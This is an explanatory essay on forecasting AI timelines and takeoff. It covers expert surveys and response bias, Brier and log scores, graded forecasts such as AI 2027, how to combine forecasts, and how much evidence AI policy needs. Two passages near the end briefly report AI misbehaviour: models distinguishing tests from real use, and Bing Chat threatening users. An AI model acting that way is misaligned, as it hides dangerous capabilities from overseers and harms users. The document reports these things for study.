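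*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) makes another criticism of that question, which is that even the slowest scenario described something close to AGI by the end of 2030. Panelists who expected slower progress had no accurate option, and seeing three ambitious scenarios may have made rapid progress seem more normal. The AGI question from 2026 doesn't have this flaw, because people could choose any year or give a low probability of AGI ever arriving.

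In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's early forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. Quoting only one expert's range, or only the experts' best guesses, therefore leaves out about half of the variation. Despite this disagreement, the vast majority of the experts' forecasts fell far short of what the leaders of AI companies were predicting.

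### What expertise in AI provides

Building AI gives researchers a good sense of which problems are close to a solution and which methods have stopped working. But the date when all work could be automated also depends on investment, chip supply and regulation, and Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may know little about these or about forecasting. Many respondents have also seen little of the field's history, since the median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years.

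Respondents gave very mixed answers even about past progress. They estimated how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade with half as much funding, data or research effort, or with a smaller fall in the cost of computing. Many answered that such a change would have made no difference or would have eliminated all progress, so Grace and colleagues suspected that some had misunderstood the question.

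People may also see the difficulties of their own work more clearly than those of other jobs. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automatable, they most often chose one in computing or mathematics (91 answers, compared with 56 for healthcare practitioners). Less than three years later, AI was writing most of the merged code at Anthropic. Their choice could still have been a considered one, because somebody has to automate all the other jobs first.

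In LEAP, the conditional medians of experts and superforecasters are three years apart. If technical knowledge strongly affected the forecast date, the two groups should give very different answers. Superforecasters used to be more sceptical. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* cites a 2022 survey in which 33 of them gave a median 25 percent chance of AGI by 2048, under a different definition. Their later agreement with the experts adds little evidence if they simply read what the experts wrote.

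### Who gets asked and who replies

Early surveys show how much the choice of respondents can affect the results. Müller and Bostrom's survey gave a median of 2040. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) counts only 29 of that survey's 170 respondents as coming from a list of the most cited AI researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on AGI, which people who think AGI is centuries away are unlikely to do. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that the AGI groups gave the earliest dates.

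AI Impacts avoids this problem by inviting everyone who publishes at the main venues, but this creates a smaller one. Frontier companies now publish less at these venues, so their researchers are probably underrepresented, even though they are the most likely to have seen unpublished evidence about how quickly AI is improving. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than those at frontier companies.

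Private knowledge could explain that difference, but so could selection, since people who expect powerful AI soon have more reason to join a company trying to build it. Surveying the same researchers before and after they join such a company would help separate the two explanations. If their forecasts moved earlier only after they joined, the company's private evidence or its culture would be the more likely cause.

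Low response rates can also bias a survey if the people who reply differ from those who don't. Suppose 50 percent of the people who reply expect high-level machine intelligence by a certain year, but only 40 percent of those who don't reply do. At a 15 percent response rate, the survey would report 50 percent, while the true share among everyone invited would be 41.5 percent. A larger sample wouldn't correct this bias if the same kind of people replied.

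AI Impacts has looked for nonresponse bias in its surveys. In 2023, 95 percent of people who answered at least one question reached the end, so few left because they disliked what they saw. Women responded at about two thirds of the average rate, but they were only about a tenth of those invited. People who had studied as undergraduates in Asia responded at 84 percent of the average rate and expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than other respondents. A representative sample would therefore probably give a slightly earlier date.

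The survey's strongest check for response bias concerns risk rather than dates. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave a median 5 percent chance of human extinction or a similar disaster, the same as the full sample. This is good evidence that a higher response rate among worried people didn't produce the risk figure. It doesn't rule out other biases, such as enthusiasts for fast progress being more likely to respond. Even so, the survey's 15 percent response rate compares well with the 4 percent for a similar large survey in 2025.

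### A small survey from October 2026

The news site Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers online from 1 to 9 October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22 percent said AGI already existed, 24 percent expected it within two years and 19 percent expected it in three to five years. Twenty-six percent said AI could already improve itself recursively.

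These dates are far earlier than those from AI Impacts and LEAP, but this doesn't show that opinion has suddenly changed. Cybernews defined AGI as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, which is much easier than outperforming everyone at every task. Chance alone could move the 22 percent figure by about eight points either way, and the respondents may not be typical of AI researchers.

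Just over half of the respondents thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, and two thirds thought it already existed or would arrive within five years, so at least 19 of the 103 must hold both views. Their early forecasts depend on a discovery, and extending a benchmark trend can't support them because the trend doesn't show when someone will make that discovery.

Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could hold this policy preference whether they expect AGI in 2030 or 2060.

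### The case for asking anyway

AI Impacts doesn't claim that its medians are reliable forecasts. Like Mowshowitz in his defence of timelines models, it argues that decisions need some guess about the future, and it adds that the guesses of many informed people are often better than the decision-maker's unstated guess. This is a good reason to run surveys, but it doesn't justify treating 2042 as a best estimate. The December 2024 answers would probably have been much the same whether AGI was going to arrive in 2030 or 2045, so their likelihood ratio between those dates is close to 1.

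Surveys are much better evidence about what experts believe. In Adamczewski's combined analysis, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 a chance above 60 percent, and another quarter gave it less than 1 percent. Experts therefore do not agree that AGI is close, though some serious researchers think it is. Researchers may not realise how divided they are. When the 2023 survey asked how far their own view of the date differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10 percent said "a lot".

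## Track records and the weight to give each forecaster

Surveys usually count every respondent equally. If some forecasters have been more accurate, their opinions should arguably count for more. Measuring their accuracy requires a way to score the probabilities they gave.

### Scoring a probability

The most common method is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question,

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

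The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave an 80 percent chance to an event that happened scores 0.04, and someone who gave it 30 percent scores 0.49. Anyone who always says 50 percent scores 0.25.

Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's expected Brier score. A forecaster who believes an event is 70 percent likely, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Saying 90 percent instead raises the expected score to 0.25, which is worse. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if forecasters can't improve their expected score by misstating their beliefs.

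The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalises confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens, forecasters who gave it 1 percent and 0.01 percent get nearly the same Brier score, 0.98 and 1.00, but the second gets twice the logarithmic penalty. People who doubt that takeoff will happen next year often disagree about how small the chance is, and their Brier scores would barely differ.

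Scores are comparable only when forecasters answer the same questions. Someone who predicts the weather in a desert will easily beat someone who predicts it in London. Researchers therefore often compare each forecaster's score with the score of a simple rule, such as assuming that nothing will change.

### Experts against simple rules

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected about 27,000 forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics, and reported the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). The experts were barely more accurate than well-informed amateurs, and less accurate than statistical rules that extended recent trends. Events they had called impossible happened about 15 percent of the time. Experts who drew on many ideas did better than those who relied on one big theory, and the experts the media consulted most did worse than their colleagues.

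Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The experts' predictions closely resembled those of non-experts and those that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is a little unfair, because only predictions that named an early date could have failed by then. But the similarity between experts and non-experts is a reason not to trust a date just because an AI researcher chose it.

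Most of those predictions came without probabilities, so nobody can calculate Brier scores for them. Luke Muehlhauser found the same problem with forecasts made at least ten years ahead, which he reviewed in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019). Most were too vague to judge, hardly any included probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare them with. He concluded that we can learn little from the historical record about how well or how badly people forecast over such periods.

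Even a careful short-range record can be hard to interpret if the predictions don't include probabilities. The annual State of AI Report makes about ten predictions for the next year and grades them in the following edition. Of the 69 it made from 2018 to 2025, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. That 48 percent success rate would be much more impressive if most of the predictions were long shots than if most were expected to come true.

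### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute avoided most of these problems in 2022 by asking 169 experts and superforecasters for probabilities on precise questions. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that the two groups gave to what happened in AI:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
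|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. If the four outcomes were independent, multiplying the ratios between the columns would favour the experts by about 65 to 1. But the rapid improvement of language models probably explains all four, so a fairer ratio is closer to the ratio for a single question, between 2 and 4.

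Across all the tournament's short-range questions, however, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. So forecasters don't always underestimate how fast technology will improve.

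Individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation, but there was still no evidence that it beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Both rules would fail to predict a sudden takeoff.

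### AI 2027 against events

The AI Futures Project made the opposite mistake at first. *AI 2027* contained dated predictions about benchmarks, computing power, revenue and other measures. In early 2026, the project compared them with what had happened in 2025 and estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress was roughly 65 percent as fast as predicted. For example, the scenario had AI scoring 85 percent on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, but actual progress was much slower.

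The overall figure depends on how the predictions are combined. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 percent, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The authors prefer the lower figures because 7 of the 15 individual predictions concerned computing power, which they consider less informative about AI's abilities. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), found that everything the scenario expected by August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, so five months of predicted progress had taken six, a pace of about 83 percent.

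AI's uplift to software research got the worst grade, at 17 percent of the predicted pace. In a discussion on Second Thoughts, the authors explained that they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the scenario's starting date. For example, if they had expected uplift to rise from 1.3 to 1.6 and now think it rose from 1.1 to 1.4, the increase matches their prediction, but measured from the original starting point it is only a third as large. The low grade therefore mostly reflects a mistake about what uplift already was in April 2025, which is weaker evidence of how well they predict growth.

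In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 percent. Part of the rise may be because they dropped older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. They also recorded clear misses. China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario expected, and a survey showed no increase in how much the public thought about AI. Three months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated that the AI-driven acceleration implied by METR's report was five months ahead of the scenario.

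The authors chose the measures and the averaging method and judged their own qualitative predictions, so readers should expect some leniency. They also published every quantitative prediction and its grade in a spreadsheet, which is more than most forecasters do.

### From benchmarks to takeoff

A commenter on Second Thoughts objected that *AI 2027* tells two stories. In the first, AI improves fairly steadily until early 2027. In the second, it suddenly takes over most white-collar work. Even if the first story proves accurate, that doesn't show that the second will come true.

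Bayes' rule makes the objection more precise. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff assigned a 70 percent probability to the events of 2025 and 2026, and someone who expects slow progress throughout assigned them 60 percent. The likelihood ratio is 70/60, or about 1.2, which hardly favours either view. The blog's writer similarly argued that the two views make similar predictions until AI is close to fully general. Lifland replied that useful evidence should appear before then, though it will need careful interpretation. Uplift is a good candidate because it must grow for a fast takeoff to happen, whereas benchmarks can improve steadily without uplift growing.

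The tournament data also give little reason to rank long-range forecasters by their short-range scores. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about existential risk by 2100, so picking the most accurate short-range forecasters would not change the group's estimate of that risk much. This doesn't prove that forecasting skill is useless for distant questions, since nobody yet knows which of those beliefs are right.

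Tetlock has found some evidence of skill over longer periods. In 2023 he and three colleagues scored forecasts that experts had made up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. The value of AI expertise in forecasting takeoff may similarly depend on whether takeoff has regularities that specialists can learn.

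Other prominent AI forecasts also can't yet be graded on their most important predictions. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades the predictions in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. It marks him wrong for predicting that secret algorithms would give American companies a durable lead. His predictions of AGI by 2027 and an intelligence explosion between 2027 and 2029 remain open.

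### Changes of mind

A forecaster's revisions can also be evidence about both the world and the forecaster. The AI Futures Project has published its members' past medians for AGI, which it defines as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project reported in that month's update.

| When they made the forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
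|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026, using the December 2025 model | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 |

In April 2026, Lifland moved his median forecast for the automated coder from 2032 to the middle of 2030. The August update made only small changes. In November, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AGI before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent, depending on the author. According to thezvi, Lifland's median for a superhuman AI researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

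Users of the forecasting platform Metaculus changed their minds less. Their median date for the first general AI system was around 2031 at the end of 2024 and October 2032 in late July 2026. Their question requires a robot to assemble a model car, so a later date is natural. The July figure predates METR's November report.

Newspapers made the December revision look larger than it was. The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* compared 2027, which had been the authors' most likely single year, with new dates in the 2030s that were medians or close to them. In a distribution with a long right-hand tail, the most likely year comes well before the median. The AI Futures Project also complained that journalists had presented the model's default output, which used Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view.

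In August the group changed its forecasts to assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its earlier documentation had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but the group admits that it hadn't thought much about this and that some members had explicitly assumed there would be none. Comparisons between forecasts made before and after the change are therefore slightly unreliable. If governments or companies do slow AI down, nobody will be able to score the new forecasts.

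### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Forecasters who expect next month's evidence to raise their confidence on average should be more confident already. Suppose someone gives a claim a 20 percent chance, and a coming test will give a positive result with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. There is a 32 percent chance of a positive result, which would raise the probability to 50 percent, and a 68 percent chance of a negative one, which would lower it to about 5.9 percent. The average, weighted by those chances, is 0.32 × 50 + 0.68 × 5.9, which is the original 20 percent.

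This rule applies to the probability of a fixed claim, such as AGI by 2035, and not to the median date. Suppose AGI has a constant 10 percent chance of arriving each year. The median is always about six and a half years away, so it moves a year later for every year in which AGI doesn't arrive. Forecasters whose dates slowly recede in this way can be reasoning perfectly, though critics sometimes mock them for it. The probability of AGI within the original ten years does follow the rule. It starts at 65 percent and after the first year either rises to 100 percent or falls to 61 percent, and the average of those two, weighted by their probabilities, is 65 percent.

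Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later four times in a row between February 2025 and January 2026. If each revision had an even chance of going either way, four in the same direction would happen one time in eight, so the run is weak evidence of a bias. His next revisions all moved the median earlier, so extrapolating from the run would have given the wrong direction.

The size of a forecaster's revisions can also be informative. The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin showed in 2021 that if a rational forecaster starts at probability p, the squares of all later changes should add up, on average, to p(1 − p) by the time the answer is known. For someone who starts at 50 percent, that is 0.25. A forecaster who goes from 50 percent to 20, then to 60, back to 20 and up to 60 again has already reached 0.57, which suggests overreaction to news. But 0.25 is an average over many questions,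 and a rational forecaster can exceed it on a single question if the evidence is contradictory.

The AI Futures authors' reversal in 2026 is consistent with both overreaction and good reasoning about a year in which the evidence changed direction. Telling the two apart would require looking at many forecasters' revisions on many questions. A steady forecast isn't a sign of accuracy either. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave 2028 as his median for human-level AI. He still gave it in 2023, which could reflect good judgement or little attention to the news.

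Mowshowitz complains on thezvi that METR's report shouldn't have surprised people, which implies that many of the November 2026 revisions were predictable. He asks what they had expected a report from inside Anthropic to say, and notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. The criticism has some merit, but a report's findings always seem easier to guess after reading them. A published October forecast of METR's conclusions would be better evidence that the revisions were predictable.

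### Weighting by test questions

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who works on risk, developed a formal method for weighting experts. Analysts ask the experts about the quantities of interest and about ten or more test quantities whose values the analysts know or will soon learn. For each quantity, every expert estimates a 5th percentile, a median, and a 95th percentile.

With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect one true value below the range, one above it, nine between the bottom of the range and the median, and nine between the median and the top. The calibration score is roughly the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would, by chance, depart from this pattern at least as much as the expert being scored. An expert with two values below the range, two above and eight in each middle section scores about 0.6. One with five in each of the four sections scores about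 0.0001.

Cooke multiplies this by a second score that rewards narrow ranges, so experts can't do well just by giving ranges too wide to be useful. The product is the expert's weight, and anyone whose calibration is too poor gets no weight. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 applications and found that the weighted combinations usually beat equal weighting on test questions that hadn't been used to set the weights.

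Weighting forecasters by their scores on test questions works only if skill on those questions carries over to the questions that matter. Analysts could easily test AI experts on next quarter's benchmark scores, company revenue or chip sales, and the resulting weights would be useful for forecasting the time horizon in 2027. But nobody can yet check any quantity closely related to the returns to research after full automation, so relying heavily on test scores to weight forecasts of those returns could reward skill at a different task.

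### Forecasters who learn from each other

Even well-calibrated forecasters add little to one another if they make the same mistakes. Suppose n forecasters are equally accurate and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ. Their average is then as good as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent forecasters. If ρ is 0.5, ten forecasters are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a million are worth no more than two.

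The AI Futures Project's history shows how such correlations arise. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025 mainly because he found Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic's model convincing, and the date he gave that August followed a conversation with Greenblatt. Lifland moved from 2038 to 2035 in 2024, partly, he thinks, because he spent time around people with shorter timelines. In 2021 he had adjusted in the other direction to allow for the likelihood that people drawn to AI safety expect AI early. Redwood Research thanked Kokotajlo, Lifland and two current METR researchers, among others, for comments on its assessment of Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027.

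Forecasters who discuss their forecasts may catch each other's mistakes, but readers go wrong if they count the resulting agreement as several independent forecasts. In August, Kokotajlo was struck that extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he became slightly more confident. He says he guessed the inputs without calculating the resulting dates, but his general sense of how soon AI will arrive could have influenced all three sets of guesses. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Kokotajlo chose his uplift doubling time partly by deferring to Lifland and Greenblatt.

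Forecasters with different data are therefore especially valuable. OpenAI's study of its own research, which Mother Jones contrasts with METR's report, found only a small increase in the rate of progress on a similar measure. The companies may be progressing differently, or one of the measurements may be off.

### Inside knowledge and conflicts of interest

Researchers at AI companies can see unreleased models and the results of failed experiments, so they should be better than outsiders at predicting the next model. In April the AI Futures Project gave a little weight to company researchers who expected automated AI research sooner than it did. It argued that if no one at the companies had thought an automated coder was possible by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some do think so must count slightly in favour. The effect is small because outsiders would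 probably find a few such optimists at any large company, whether or not automation was close.

Insiders' advantage should shrink for more distant dates, since access to an unreleased model helps them predict next spring more than 2035. Their forecasts are also useful only if they are precise. Redwood Research gave Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but wished Anthropic had included intermediate predictions that people could check sooner. Using its own definition of powerful AI, Redwood put the chance of reaching it by early 2027 at around 6 percent.

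Company employees usually own shares, and a forecast of fast progress can attract investors, customers and recruits. Outside investors have similar interests. Aschenbrenner, for example, went on to run a fund that invests in AI. Nonprofits have incentives too, because donors who worry about AI may give more when danger seems close. Mother Jones reports that no METR employee held shares in Anthropic when METR wrote its November assessment, but that METR has acknowledged strong social ties between some of its staff and AI company employees. It also describes the field as a small world. For example, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, is married to Paul Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board.

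Concern for reputation can bias a forecaster toward early or late dates. AI 2027 will look prescient if AI takes over research that year, and a writer known for scepticism will look foolish. Statements that go against the forecaster's interest therefore deserve extra weight. AI Futures publicly moved its dates later over the winter, despite headlines about a delayed apocalypse, which is some evidence that it wasn't simply defending 2027. Redwood Research likewise published its own error. It had predicted that time horizons on easily checked software tasks would be about 4 times longer than on METR's tasks, then found that they were about 20 times longer.

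Kokotajlo was prepared to lose his OpenAI shares rather than sign an agreement not to criticise the company. That is strong evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be badly calibrated. A conflict of interest, like unpublished evidence, should bring a claim's likelihood ratio closer to 1. Treating a company's prediction of fast progress as evidence of slow progress would make sense only if companies were more likely to predict fast progress when it wasn't coming than when it was.

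### Combining the forecasts

Suppose three forecasters put the probability that AI will fully automate AI research by a certain year at 5, 20 and 60 percent. The mean is 28 percent. Another method converts the probabilities to odds (0.053, 0.25 and 1.5) and takes their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. This gives odds of 0.27, or a probability of 21 percent.

| Method | Forecasts of 5, 20 and 60% | Forecasts of 0.1, 20 and 60% |
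|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 28% | 27% |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 21% | 7% |

In the second column, the lowest forecaster is far more confident. The mean hardly moves, but the geometric mean falls by two thirds, and a single forecast of zero would reduce it to zero. Giving one forecaster this much influence over the group's answer is reasonable if they have excellent grounds for their confidence, but not if they carelessly chose a number to mean "very unlikely".

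The mean is defensible when the forecasters represent rival theories and the reader thinks each theory is equally likely to be right. For example, one forecaster might hold that limited computing power will stop a software feedback loop, and another that it won't. The reader's probability is then a third of 5 percent plus a third of 20 percent plus a third of 60 percent. As evidence arrives, the reader should give more weight to the theories that predicted it better.

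The geometric mean of odds is defensible when the forecasters have seen much the same evidence and differ mainly in how strong they think it is. It also handles new evidence consistently. If all three forecasters learn something with a likelihood ratio of 2, updating each forecast and then combining them gives 35 percent, and so does combining them first and then updating. With the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, the first order gives 39 percent and the second gives 44 percent.

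Neither method suits forecasters who each have separate evidence. Suppose three people start at 20 percent and each reaches 60 percent through an independent discovery with a likelihood ratio of 6. Both methods give 60 percent, but someone who knew all three discoveries would multiply the starting odds of 0.25 by 6 × 6 × 6 and reach 98 percent. If all three had moved to 60 percent because of the same METR report, 60 percent would be right. Forecasters who publish their main sources alongside their probabilities let readers judge how much their evidence overlaps.

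## How much evidence a decision needs

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI before forecasters agree on what will happen. Some sceptics say that anyone who predicts a takeoff must prove it, and that until then everyone else can plan for slow progress. Others reply that waiting for proof is also risky.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad puts the burden of proof on people who predict an intelligence explosion. He argues against the strong claim that self-improving AI will become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 18 months. Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that AI may come close to human intelligence, but he gives five reasons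 to doubt that its intelligence would then grow so fast.

He starts from the principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. By "extraordinary" claims he means ones with a low prior probability, so the principle follows from Bayes' rule. But the principle doesn't set the prior. A thousandfold rise in intelligence within 18 months should have a much lower prior than three years of ordinary AI progress within one year, so evidence too weak for the first claim could be enough for the second.

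Good ideas also get harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, continued from 1971 to 2014 only because research effort grew 18-fold. But this doesn't show that growth must slow. Transistor counts doubled about 21 times in that period while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort produced about five doublings of transistor count, a return to research of about 5. AI software may well have lower returns than chips did, but existing estimates fall on both sides of 1, the threshold above which a software feedback loop speeds up.

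A single bottleneck can also hold back growth. If some steps of an algorithm can't be sped up, they limit how fast the whole algorithm can run, but researchers can sometimes replace those steps, as the NanoGPT records suggest. A shortage of computing power for experiments is a more serious bottleneck for AI research, and the two estimates of how easily researchers can work around it contradict each other.

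Physical limits must eventually stop any growth. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. These limits apply to chips, but a takeoff could come from software. Software has limits too, though nobody has measured how far away they are.

Thorstad's last reason is that exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. But whether gains look linear depends on the scale. A chess player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games for each one lost, so if a player's rating rises steadily, their odds against a fixed opponent grow by the same factor every year. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a measure that grows exponentially, and METR's time horizon is one. Neither ratings nor time horizons measure intelligence itself, so this premise provides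 little evidence about takeoff speed.

Thorstad is more convincing when he criticises the arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that more intelligent designers build proportionately more intelligent machines, but supported this with only one comparison, between Alan Turing and an average person. Bostrom assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant while computers improved, when it had risen 18-fold. Newer takeoff models use measured returns, but the measurements don't justify confidence in an explosion either. Thorstad goes further and says it should be uncontroversial that the hypothesis is false. His five reasons don't establish this for milder accelerations, which could still matter a great deal.

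### What counts as evidence

The January 2026 forum post *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation* holds short timelines to a similar standard, calling for the kind of evidence behind evidence-based policy, meaning studies that survive scrutiny and replication. It compares timelines models like the one behind *AI 2027* to budgets for a new railway, in which politicians who want the line assume many passengers and their opponents assume few. It also objects to treating progress on coding tests as evidence of progress in all work, which is a fair criticism of many forecasts.

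One commenter replied that accepted methods fail too. Alzheimer's research with doctored images attracted a lot of funding, and studies of priming (the idea that small cues change how people behave) looked solid until other researchers tried to repeat them. Another commenter answered that such failures are a reason to check more, not to trust self-published reports. Both are right. Peer review and replication make a false result less likely, which raises a study's likelihood ratio, but a study without them can still be evidence.

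The writer would give almost no weight to evidence below the bar, and warns that accepting it would let in arguments for creationism. But the complexity of life is poor evidence for creationism because evolution also predicts it, not because it fails a formal standard. Excluding all weak evidence can also lead to errors. Suppose ten independent studies each favor a hypothesis with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. Someone who initially gives the hypothesis a 20 percent chance should reach 94 percent after counting them all, while someone who dismisses each one stays at 20. Studies of AI progress overlap, so their combined effect would be smaller, but not zero.

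The first commenter also argued that keeping the status quo is itself a decision. The writer answered that the real alternative to spending money on AI risk is spending it on causes with better evidence. That is a reasonable way to think about a charity's budget, but comparing the causes still requires an estimate of what AI will do. A government that assumes people will still do most AI research in 2035 is relying on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down.

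Slow progress isn't the obvious default. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament struggled to beat a rule that extended current trends, and if METR's trends continued, AI would complete month-long test tasks about half the time in 2027. Anyone who expects AI to reach that level only in the 2040s needs evidence that the trend will slow, just as anyone who expects a takeoff needs evidence that it will speed up.

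### The evidence dilemma

In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is especially severe for takeoff, because AI that sped up AI research would also shorten the time left to collect data. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress before 2030 will slow down, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically. They also warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so developers could miss dangerous capabilities before release.

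Some policymakers have responded by asking for more evidence. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that governments should require strong evidence of a risk before making major policy commitments.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that such demands can delay the work that would produce the evidence. AI companies have reasons not to share what they know. After Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Lawyers also warn companies against writing down dangers, because opponents could use the documents in court. If governments wait for evidence of harm before requiring disclosure,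 they may never see that evidence.

Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they do it. They accept that limited understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner. Their 15 proposals include registering powerful models even if the developer never releases them, reporting how much computing power developers use and for what, and requiring independent risk assessments. The reports on computing power would include some of the numbers that takeoff modellers lack. Registration would cost companies little, but independent assessments would cost more and could expose commercial secrets.

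Bommasani and a larger group have since made similar recommendations, including more disclosure by AI companies and legal protection for outside researchers. Both sides now seem to agree that governments should produce evidence as well as wait for it. That leaves the harder question of how much evidence would justify expensive restrictions.

### Costs set the standard

The evidence a measure needs depends on what it costs and how much harm it would prevent. In the simplest case, a measure is worth taking if

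probability of the loss > cost of the measure / loss it would avert

A measure that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is worth taking if the probability of that loss is above 2 percent. If the measure costs $20 million, the probability must be above 40 percent. Both thresholds double if the measure would prevent only half the loss.

| Cost of the measure | Probability needed if it averts the whole loss of 50 | Probability needed if it averts half |
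|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 10% | 20% |
| 20 | 40% | 80% |
| 30 | 60% | Never worth taking |

Whether there is enough evidence of a dangerous takeoff to act on depends on the measure being considered. Suppose one adviser gives such a takeoff a 5 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent. Both should support a fully effective measure that costs 1 percent of the losses a takeoff would cause, but only the second should support one that costs 20 percent. A new study with a likelihood ratio of 2 would raise the first adviser's estimate to about 10 percent, which wouldn't change either of that adviser's decisions.

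The forum post's writer accepts something close to this. The writer wants strong evidence before any drastic action on AI, but supports including hypothetical AI threats in general emergency planning, such as Finland's policy of keeping critical services running through unexpected crises. Such planning costs little and would help in other crises too.

### What the threshold leaves out

Costs are often uncertain, and the calculation should use the average cost rather than the most likely one. If a measure has a 90 percent chance of costing 1 and a 10 percent chance of costing 100, its average cost is 10.9, and the required probability rises from 2 to 22 percent. A rule could have costs like these if there were a small chance that it would accidentally block valuable medical research.

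The probability may also depend heavily on one assumption. Suppose three equally plausible assumptions about the time-horizon trend give probabilities of 1, 3 and 30 percent. The average is about 11 percent, which justifies the measure that costs 1, but nearly all of it comes from the third assumption. It could be worth testing that assumption before taking a more expensive measure.

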